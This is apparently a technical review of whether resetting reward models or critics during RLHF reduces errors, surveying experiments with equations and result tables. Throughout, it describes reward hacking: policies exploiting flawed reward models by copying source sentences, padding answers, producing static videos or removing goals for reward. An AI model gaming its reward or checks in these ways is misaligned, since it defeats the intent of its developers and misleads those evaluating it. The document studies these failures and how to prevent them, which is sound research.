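After five steps, the warm-started head still ranks the padded answer slightly ahead, while the other two rank it correctly. But the head that started from zero barely separates the old winners from the old losers. Trained to the end, all three would reach 0.12 on the padded answer and 0.82 on the old pairs. A reset therefore corrects the error faster but loses correct knowledge, and training for longer would give a better result than stopping after five steps, with or without a reset. This matters for reward models because researchers often train them on each label only once, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

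If the backbone is also trained, the loss has many minima, which may fit the labelled pairs equally well but score other answers differently. The starting weights influence which minimum training reaches, as they did in Ash and Adams's deep networks. Retraining the whole reward model from its pretrained checkpoint can therefore produce a model without the old error, or one with a new error.

The backbone can also produce errors that no head can correct. Suppose training on the old data merged quality and length into a single feature, their sum. Old winners score two units higher than old losers on this feature, and the padded answer scores 1.5 units higher than the concise one. Any head with a positive weight ranks the padded answer above the concise one, and any head with a negative weight ranks all the old pairs incorrectly. Resetting the head cannot fix this, even with the corrective label.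 The backbone has to separate the two features again, and returning it to its pretrained weights might make that easier.

Old weights can also slow a correction. In a linear head, a confidently wrong prediction produces a large gradient in the right direction, so overconfidence alone does not block learning. In deep networks, dormant units and other damage can weaken the gradient before it reaches the weights that need to change. Developers can check for this by repeating Nikishin and colleagues' buffer experiment with the reward model's labels.

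### Errors that come back after a reset

Consistent errors in the labels, such as a bias towards padded answers, are the most obvious errors that a reset does not remove, because the fresh reward model trains on the same labels.

Errors in cases that the data does not cover also survive a reset. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give an example in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model on a small grid game in which an agent earns a point for reaching a goal square. The training targets were the true rewards, with no noise or human bias. The model learned to give no reward while a goal was visible and a full point when none was. Its scores were still correct on games like those in training, because the agent covers the goal on reaching it.

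The researchers tested this by editing the images. When they removed the goal, the model gave almost a full point even though the agent had reached nothing. After they added a second goal, the model gave about zero when the agent reached the first one. No game in the training data distinguished the two rules, so a model reset and retrained on the same games could easily learn the same rule again.

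In the Atari game Seaquest, a reward model relied on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model tracked the ball instead. What a reward model learns therefore depends on small details of its data, and a reset leaves those details unchanged. A wrong rule does not always cause bad behaviour. In a version of the grid game with two goals, a policy trained on the faulty reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. That policy would fail if the game contained an object that removes the goals, because the agent would earn more reward by removing them than by reaching them.

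Finally, a reset can bring back errors from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two families of open models. Each reward model scored every word or word-piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma group had an average of five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama group had 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

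The pretrained language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training. To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause, Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The bias appeared again and persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. Returning a reward model to its pretrained checkpoint would restore this bias in full, and training on the new labels would have to overcome it. Starting from a different base model might remove the bias but would introduce that model's own biases.

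Adding a new head to the old backbone has a similar limit. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines a method that retrains only a classifier's last layer, using a small dataset balanced so that a misleading feature no longer goes along with the correct label. This can improve accuracy on the groups where the classifier did worst, but the network remains susceptible to misleading features. Because the method also changes the data, any improvement is not evidence that resetting the head alone would help.

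| Error | Same labels after a reset | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent labeller bias | Returns | Better labels or instructions |
| Uncovered answers | May return or change | Labels on those answers |
| Bias from the pretrained backbone | Returns with the checkpoint | More corrective data or another base model |
| Correction in the data but not in the weights | May disappear | Longer training or a reset |

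### Testing a learned reward on a new policy

A reward model can appear sound because the policy that trained alongside it never reached its errors. Researchers can check for this by freezing the reward model and training a new policy against it from scratch. This resets only the policy and uses no new labels.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first trained a policy, the sampler, together with a reward model, using 2,000 comparisons spread over 50 rounds. A simulated labeller made the comparisons using the true reward. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from random weights.

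The researchers varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million total steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, samplers earned more true reward but relearners earned less. For each setting, they repeated the reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model, so one unlucky run does not explain the pattern.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the mix of training data. A sampler that trains for longer between labelling rounds soon runs well, so most of its comparisons show good running. The reward model is then trained on few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with, and its rewards are a poor guide for that policy. This remains a hypothesis because they did not add the missing examples and retest. In a simple 10-by-10 grid game, longer sampler training did not harm relearners.

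A second grid game had an inside room and an outside room. The sampler stayed inside, so the reward model learned little about the outside and sometimes gave false high rewards there. Some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. Retraining a single reward model from another random start would probably move the false rewards elsewhere, because the training data has no labels to correct them.

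*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures in reward functions learned from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. On the four-legged Ant robot, a new policy trained on the learned reward earned a negative true score. On three other robots, new policies plateaued well below the expert's level.

To fix this, Sapora and colleagues kept data from every past policy, used several reward networks, and reset the policy at random during reward learning, less and less often as training went on. They did not reset the reward networks. Each restarted policy revisited the clumsy states of early training, which gave the reward networks new data about them. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better. The researchers changed several things at once, including the regularisation, but their design addresses the same gap in coverage.

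A targeted correction may do better than starting again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, began with a flawed reward function written by a person and trained a network to add a correction:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}} = \hat r_{\text{written}} + g.$$

In each round, simulated labellers compared attempts by the current policy with attempts by a fixed reference policy. The training loss kept $g$ close to zero when the written reward already ranked a pair correctly. When the written reward ranked a pair wrongly, the loss favoured lowering the worse attempt's score over raising the better one's. Performance was lower and less stable without these two rules.

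The researchers then trained new policies on the repaired rewards, with three random seeds. The policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. When training continued beyond the length used during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. Whether a new policy passes the test can therefore depend on how long it trains. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for only as many steps as they used during the repair.

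These tests are harsher than most restarts in RLHF. A reset policy starts from the SFT model, which already writes fluent answers. Most preference data comes from similar models, so the reward model should be most reliable on the policy's early outputs. The risk of reward-model errors is greater if developers keep only comparisons from recent, heavily trained policies and then reset the policy to the SFT model.

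### When new labels reinforce the error

Collecting labels on the current policy's answers to fill gaps may leave the reward model's underlying error in place, because the policy determines which answers people label. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors.

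Their simplest proof uses a linear reward model and a policy that always picks the best action for the current weights. With a penalty on large actions, that action is $y = w/\beta$, a scaled copy of the reward model's weights. Retraining on the action's true value by gradient descent then gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \lambda_{\text{wd}} + \frac{\eta e}{\beta}\right) w,$$

where $e$ is the true value minus the predicted value, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$ is the weight decay. Everything in the brackets is a single number, so the weights can grow or shrink but never change direction. If the reward model begins by valuing quality and length equally, the policy increases both together, and labels on its actions never show which one matters. Every label is accurate, and the error still survives.

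Under the proof's conditions, the policy settles on a suboptimal action. A random reset would give the reward model a new direction, but that direction would almost certainly be wrong too, and the same loop would preserve it. Actions from another source, such as an earlier policy, could break the loop.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a small neural network as the reward model. The policy chose actions from a ten-dimensional space with one best point, and the reward model trained on recent actions and their true values. Ordinary retraining first improved the policy but then left it short of the best point. Increasing the number of remembered actions from one to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every past action did. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 also helped reliably. In the run that kept every action, the reward model recovered without having its weights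 reset. These results favour keeping old data and using a large enough model before trying resets.

Their general analysis compares an ordinary policy, which treats the reward model as fixed, with one that takes its next retraining into account. For pairwise labels, the second policy maximises an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{w^*}(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\bar g \cdot \mathcal I(x,y,y')\big], \qquad \mathcal I(x,y,y') = -H^{-1}\nabla_w \ell(x,y,y';w^*).$$

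Here $w^*$ holds the retrained reward model's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one pair and $H$ is the curvature of the full training loss. The influence $\mathcal I$ describes how the weights would move if the pair $(y,y')$ counted slightly more. The vector $\bar g$ describes how the average score of the policy's answers changes as the weights move. Their product therefore gives how much labelling this answer would change the policy's later scores.

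If the reward model overrates an answer, accurate labels will lower the answer's score, so the second term usually reduces its effective reward. An underrated answer usually gets a bonus. But the exact term rewards whatever raises later scores, whether or not it makes them more accurate. If the labels are biased, a policy that looks ahead could benefit from reinforcing the bias.

The derivation requires a bounded set of prompts and answers, smooth functions and a policy that gives every answer some probability. It also requires the reward model's loss to have a single minimum, with positive curvature in every direction. A frozen backbone with a penalised linear head meets this condition, but full networks generally don't. In the small network, the researchers measured the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature at every one.

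Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the second term to the policy's reward. It replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which avoids an enormous calculation, and looks only at how labelling an answer would change that answer's own score:

$$-\big(P_w(y\succ y') - P^*(y\succ y')\big)\;\nabla_w r(x,y)\cdot\big(\nabla_w r(x,y)-\nabla_w r(x,y')\big).$$

$P_w$ is the reward model's prediction and $P^*$ is the true preference. In the quality-length example, suppose the concise answer has features $(1,0)$ and the padded one has $(0.5,2)$. The old head scores them 1 and 2.5. If the reward model predicts that people will choose the padded answer 82% of the time, but they would actually choose it 12% of the time, the correction is $-0.70 \times 3.75 \approx -2.6$. At full strength, this lowers the padded answer's effective reward to about −0.1, below the concise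 answer's score.

The true preference is normally unknown, so a second version estimates the reward model's error from how the model's prediction changed in the latest update. A drop in the score suggests the model had overrated the answer. This version would be hard to combine with resets, because a sudden change in the weights would look like a correction from the labels.

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, as the policy for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. The reward model had a frozen backbone and a trainable head. Each round, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest selection score. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied a comparison answer and the preference label, and the head trained on that pair. A larger language model judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common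 misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO with estimated errors against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight alone. That version used the frozen Llama to evaluate every candidate answer, while ordinary retraining used it only to label the chosen one. The frozen Llama also favored answers to which it assigned high probability, and the policy had started as the same model. The correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does.

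The version with estimated errors had no such help, and its advantage was small and came from a single training run per method. The comparison also left out the untrained policy, so we can't tell whether ordinary retraining made the answers worse or only improved them less. No run reset the reward model's head. Because gradients were accumulated over four rounds, the head received only 125 updates, probably too few to reach the single minimum, so a reset might have changed the outcome even in this simple set-up.

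## Does retraining the reward model from a fresh start reduce reward hacking?

When developers restart a reward model during RLHF, they usually train it on new labels too, and this combination reduces reward hacking. Most of the improvement seems to come from the new labels, because the first round's reward model also starts fresh and policies still exploit it badly. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of the fresh start by comparing a restarted reward model with one that kept its old weights and trained on the same labels.

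### Nineteen fresh starts in one run

Ziegler and colleagues restarted their reward model 19 times during a single PPO run, while the policy kept its weights. They set the number of labels needed before PPO's $n$th answer by the rule

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ the final number and $N_\pi$ the total number of answers, two million. Halfway through the run, three quarters of the additional labels had arrived. The retrainings came at evenly spaced label counts, so about three quarters of them also fell in the first half.

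The researchers rescaled the scores so that those for the original model's answers had a mean of zero and a variance of one. This kept each new head from shifting the scores or changing their spread.

Restarting also controls how often the reward model trains on each label. Ziegler and colleagues restarted the model at each retraining and went through the labels only once, to avoid overfitting, so each new model saw every label once. If they had kept the old weights and still gone through all the labels at each retraining, the earliest labels would have had 20 passes by the end and the newest only one. This kind of imbalance produced primacy bias in game-playing agents.

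The researchers compared this online method with an offline one, in which the reward model trained only on labelled answers from the original language model. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a descriptive style, the two policies did about equally well, with the online policy winning 50% and 52% of comparisons. Labels on the policy's own answers can therefore matter a lot. The comparison doesn't test the reset, because both reward models started from the original language model with a random head.

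Retraining the reward model from a fresh start 19 times did not stop the summarisers from learning to copy whole sentences from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labellers treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. If so, every new batch of labels trained the fresh reward model to favour copying.

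### Four rounds of new labels

Later projects often restarted the policy too. Wolf and colleagues trace this approach to Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who used it in *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022). Reward models had been unreliable on high-scoring answers, apparently because their training data contained few of them. Bai's team collected new labels in each round and retrained the policy from the SFT model. Any improvement between rounds could therefore come from the new labels, the restarted policy, or changes to the reward model.

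Wolf and colleagues studied these choices in a controlled setting. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them.
2. The reward model restarted from its base checkpoint and made five passes through its training labels.
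3. The policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the policy could move far from its starting point.

The researchers varied which labels the reward model trained on, whether older reward models also contributed to the reward, and where the policy started. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept positive gold scores even past that point. This was true whether the reward model trained on all the labels so far, on an equal-sized sample from each round, or only on the newest labels. Pooling all the labels worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Sampling equally from each round came next, slightly ahead of using only the newest labels.

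The version with only the newest labels gives the clearest evidence about resets. Its reward models started from the same checkpoint in every round and trained on labels for the same number of instructions. The main difference between rounds was that a more heavily trained policy had written the answers in later ones. So the improvement from the first round to the fourth can't have come from the restart, which was the same in both. This version had only four seeds, but the collapse in the first round supports the same conclusion, because the policy hacked a reward model that had no earlier round to inherit errors from.

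Gains became small after three rounds, and a gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also put the two sets of scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions moved closer together while the policy's answers resembled the labelled ones, then moved apart at high KL, so each reward model was reliable only near its own data.

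In theory, repeated retraining could end at a reward model that needs no further correction. Wolf and colleagues describe such a model with a condition from earlier research on predictions that influence their own data:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of prompts and answers after a policy has trained against reward model $\phi^*$, and $\ell$ is the reward model's loss. If developers retrain $\phi^*$ on that policy's answers, they get $\phi^*$ back. Repeated retraining quickly reaches such a reward model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally doesn't meet the last condition. The theory also gives no reason to prefer a reset, because the starting weights don't matter when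 the loss is strongly convex, as it is with the penalised linear head.

### Carrying old reward models forward

Some of the runs by Wolf and colleagues kept the older reward models in use. One version averaged the weights of every reward model trained so far:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde\phi_i,$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ holds the weights from round $i$. By the fourth round, three quarters of this average comes from older reward models. If errors left in old weights did serious damage, the averaged model should have done clearly worse than the newest model alone. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the two performed about equally well. This is only weak evidence against the need for resets, because averaging differs from continued training and can cancel out errors that vary from round to round.

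Averaging the reward models' scores did no better than averaging their weights. But with 160-million-parameter reward models, using the mean or minimum score helped much more, and both came close to the results from pooled labels by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point made a large difference. One comparison used two versions that sampled labels from all rounds in the same way, but one restarted the policy from the SFT model each round and the other continued from the previous round's policy. The restarted policy improved in every round. The continued policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the policy with little variety in its answers.

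They also tried starting each round's policy partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. This led to steady improvement on average but didn't fix the runs with the worst over-optimisation. Each policy trained against a fresh reward model with new labels, so correcting the reward model isn't always enough once the policy has learned to exploit it.

### A fresh start on the same labels

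Ackermann and colleagues come closer to testing a reset by itself, because they collect no labels after the first round. They initialise the reward model from the SFT model. Each retraining took 42 minutes, the same as the first training, which suggests a full restart, although they don't say so. They then continue training the policy against the new reward model.

With a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, three rounds of this method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries and from 66.1% to 69.5% on short chat answers, with one seed each. A gold reward model judged these comparisons. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, supplied both the labels and the judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

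The method changes several parts of the run together, so the researchers also tested some of the changes separately, using one seed:

| What changed between stages of training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PPO) | 59.6% |
| Critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

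With two retrainings, the gain was 12.1 points, but moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of them, which leaves 4.2 for the retraining. The same subtraction leaves 1.1 points for the version with one retraining. Results varied between seeds by two or three points in the main summarisation experiment, so even the 4.2-point gain is uncertain.

The retrained reward model also gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. For a labelled pair, let $\rho$ be the probability that the current policy writes both answers, divided by the same probability for the SFT model. The weight on the pair is

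$$w = \left(\frac{\rho}{0.9 + 0.1\rho}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The tiny exponent keeps a few pairs from dominating the training, but it also makes the weights nearly equal. The weight $w$ never exceeds 1.0023, however large $\rho$ is. Even if the current policy is $e^{50}$ times less likely than the SFT model to write the pair, $w$ is still about 0.95. The reward model therefore retrains on almost the same data as before, so the method is close to a plain reset.

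Stronger weighting didn't consistently help. In a separate test with one retraining and a simpler weight, $\rho^\eta$, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% as $\eta$ rose from 0.001 to 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from the restart. A reward model with a different random head makes some different mistakes, so answers the policy learned to give because the old model overrated them may score lower under the new one. Retraining without weights, with the KL reference moved in the same way, would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

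Policies did best when the reward model was retrained every 100,000 samples and much worse when it was retrained every 10,000, perhaps because the method also resets the critic, which then needs time to become accurate. The win rate leveled off with further rounds, reaching 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Wolf and colleagues found a similar plateau with new labels.

### New labels without a restart

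Other systems keep the reward model's weights and update them continually. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human labellers.

Their periodic version resembles the experiments above. After every 25,600 labels, it resets the reward model and the policy to their initial weights, fits the reward model to all the labels so far, and trains the policy again. The online version never resets either network. After each batch of 64 labels, it updates the reward model once and then the policy.

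Both versions did much better than offline training, in which the original policy writes all the labelled answers. The best results came from an extended online version that estimates the reward model's uncertainty. It adds 100 small heads to the reward model and requests a label for the pair of answers on which the heads disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline policy trained on 200,000. By then its reward model had been updated about 300 times without a reset, so continuing from old weights can work well.

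However, the comparison between the periodic and online versions doesn't isolate the effect of the reset. The online version updates the reward model 400 times as often per label. It also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from groups of 16, while the periodic version uses random pairs. Asghari and colleagues chose continual updates partly because periodic retraining takes more compute as the interval shrinks.

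Primacy bias is also less likely in the online version because it updates the main reward model only once per batch, so early labels get no more passes than later ones. Ziegler's reward model achieved the same balance by retraining from a fresh start, but the online version can keep its old weights.

Earlier online methods had a different problem. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. This could look like a stale reward model, but Asghari and colleagues fixed it by changing only the policy's update. For a pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, they multiply the policy gradient for $y$ by

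$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that $y$ wins and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Suppose $p$ is 0.8. Without $\epsilon$, the better answer gets a push of 0.3 and the worse one a push of −0.3. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the pushes become 0.35 and −0.25, so the policy gets more encouragement than discouragement overall. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also avoided the collapse, but with worse results. Developers who see a policy collapse shouldn't assume that the reward model needs a reset.

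### When continual updates are not enough

In *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters learned to exploit its reward model even though the reward model kept training on current outputs. The reward model reads the generator's internal features and adds a small scoring network, and only this network changes when the reward model is updated.

With the scoring network frozen, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. The generator had shifted to producing kinds of videos that the scoring network scored highly but had never been trained on.

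Su and colleagues then updated the scoring network from its current weights, about ten times for every update to the generator. They collected no new human labels. Using saved human preferences, they trained the network to rank a preferred real video above both a less preferred one and the generator's latest video for the same prompt.

These updates alone didn't prevent reward hacking. At two learning rates, the movement score rose to 83.72 and 89.67, then fell to 16.67 and 19.44. The videos had become almost static, which improves scores for consistency between frames. The scoring network had trained on the generator's latest videos throughout, so outdated data probably didn't cause the hacking.

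The full method also changes the generator's objective so that it gets no extra reward for scoring higher than a matching real video. Another term keeps the generator's internal features close to those of the real video. This version remained stable through step 600, with a movement score of 86.72. Its total score on VBench, a video quality benchmark, was 84.92, compared with 83.96 for the original generator, but its score for keeping subjects consistent from frame to frame fell from 96.35 to 92.89. Removing the incentive to keep raising scores stabilized training, which frequent updates alone had not done, and the scoring network never needed a reset.

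### Reward models that label their own data

New human labels are expensive, so some methods use labels from the reward model or the policy instead. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group and train the reward model as if a person had preferred the highest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates padded answers, a padded answer may get the highest score, and the update then reinforces the error.

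The simplest version updates only the reward model's head, without a reset. Huang and colleagues tested it with RLOO, a training method that compares answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. On Reddit summaries, the policy's win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. On general chat questions with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% to 31.0%. Giving the reward model extra training on existing preference data lowered the win rate on summaries almost as much, to 67.3%, so self-made labels may not explain all of the drop.

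The full method, R2M, also gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states through a small attention layer. It trains that layer and the head continually and leaves the backbone frozen. Win rates rose to 81.6% on summaries and 34.5% on chat. With the Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Both versions kept their old weights, so the improvement seems to come from the extra information from the policy.

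Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the whole reward model from its previous weights at every step. An additional head predicts the average score for each prompt. The method labels answers well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and drops the rest. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with the improving reward model had a length-corrected win rate of 54.24% instead of 51.68% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. These gains are modest, but continued training on its own judgments didn't ruin the reward model.

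An older approach labels answers by whether they agree with the policy's other answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, sample ten answers to each prompt from the trained policy and group them by meaning. If one group is large enough, they label an answer from it as better than one from outside it. They retrain the reward model on these synthetic pairs and the original human preferences, then train the policy again from the SFT model. Human judges preferred the new policy's answers to a reference model's 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO.

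Ackermann and colleagues did not reliably reproduce that advantage. Their reimplementation of the method did worse than PPO in three of four tests. On summaries with the Pythia model, it averaged 57.1% against PPO's 62.9%, and results varied widely between seeds.

Resetting the reward model does little to protect against errors in self-generated labels, because the new model would learn many of the same errors. Human preferences collected earlier can reduce their effect, but only for the kinds of answers those preferences cover.

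### Isolating the effect of the fresh start

The experiments differ in much more than the reward model's starting weights:

| Work | Reward model starts each update from | Labels after the first round | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Original language model, new head | New human labels, pooled with old ones | Continues |
| Wolf and colleagues | Base checkpoint, new head | New labels from a gold model | Restarts, partly restarts or continues |
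| Ackermann and colleagues | Apparently the SFT model | No new labels, old ones reweighted | Continues |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | Initial weights | New simulated labels, pooled with old ones | Restarts |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | Current weights | New simulated labels | Continues |
| Su and colleagues | Current weights | Old human preferences and new generated videos | Continues |
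| Huang and colleagues | Current weights | Labels from the reward model's own scores | Continues |
| Wang and colleagues | Current weights | Labels from the reward model's own scores | Continues |

A direct test would branch from a single run. After the first round, researchers would save the policy and the reward model and collect one batch of new labels. They would then train three reward models on the same pooled labels: one from the old weights, one from the old weights with a new head, and one from the pretrained checkpoint with a new head. Finally, they would train a copy of the saved policy against each reward model and compare gold scores at equal KL.

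Each reward model should train until its accuracy on held-out comparisons stops improving, so that the result doesn't depend on stopping early. The test also needs several fresh reward models with different random heads, because switching to any new model might lower the scores of hacked answers, which could be mistaken for the removal of a stale error.

Such a test would take little compute at the scale Wolf and colleagues used. For each seed, their four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 more. Adding a warm-started version with eight seeds would take roughly 420 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs.

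The number of rounds and passes would probably affect the result. With Wolf's five passes per round over pooled labels, a warm-started reward model would have trained on the first labels 20 times by the end of round four, and on the newest labels five times. Four rounds may be too few for this to do much harm. After 20 rounds, it would have trained on the first labels 100 times and the newest still only five. That is closer to the conditions that damaged game-playing agents, so a fresh start would be more likely to help.

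Until someone runs this test, training time is a reasonable basis for choosing between full restarts and updating the current weights. Two retrainings added 104 minutes, or about 19%, to a run by Ackermann and colleagues that otherwise took 549 minutes. That is practical for a few large batches of labels, and restarting from the pretrained checkpoint keeps the model from training on early labels more times than on later ones. When labels arrive continually in small batches, full restarts quickly become impractical, and updating the current weights once per batch has worked well.

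## Does resetting the critic help when training language models?

When developers replace a reward model partway through RLHF, the critic still predicts the old model's scores. Resetting the critic is one remedy, but it can't remove the reward model's errors, because a new critic learns from the same scores as the old one. Most of the evidence for language models comes from studies of new critics at the start of a run. A new critic can do harm until it is trained, which is a reason to retrain the existing critic instead of resetting it.

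### What a wrong critic can change

PPO builds on the policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each token according to how the answer turned out:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R - V(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $a_t$ is the next token, $R$ is the reward for the finished answer and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of it. The difference $R - V(s_t)$ is the advantage, and the prediction serves as a baseline. On average, the baseline contributes nothing:

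$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Token probabilities add up to one, so any change that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. A baseline that depends only on the text so far multiplies all these changes by the same number, so they still cancel. The expected update is therefore the same whether the critic is perfect, useless or absent.

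The critic does affect how noisy the updates are. Suppose a policy picks token A or B with equal probability, where A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and a single weight sets the log-odds of A. If the critic gives a baseline of 0.5, both tokens produce a gradient of 0.25. If it gives a baseline of 10, A produces −4.5 and B produces 5. The average is still 0.25, but it takes about 360 samples to bring the typical error in that average down to 0.25.

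The cancellation requires a baseline that doesn't depend on how the current answer turned out. *T1* trains its critic on each batch before training its policy, but it computes the advantages from the predictions the critic made before that training. The cancellation is exact only for the first policy update on a batch. PPO often makes several updates per batch, and its clipping complicates the average in the later ones.

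### How critic errors can bias the policy

PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big(r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where $r_{t+l}$ is the reward received at each token. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving $R - V(s_t)$. Suppose instead that $\lambda$ is below 1, the only reward comes at the end, and $n$ tokens remain, including $a_t$. The sum then becomes

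$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{n-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The last term is still a harmless baseline. The predictions in the middle are not, because the later texts $s_{t+k}$ all contain the token $a_t$. If the critic is wrong by $e(s)$, the expected gradient for that token changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k})\Big].$$

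At the common setting of λ = 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the actual reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. Almost everything else comes from the critic.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that PPO can use any value function here without adding bias to the policy gradient. But its derivation only removes $V(s_t)$ from the expected gradient. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage estimate still includes the critic's predictions for later states, and errors in those can bias the gradient. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes this setting as trading variance for bias.

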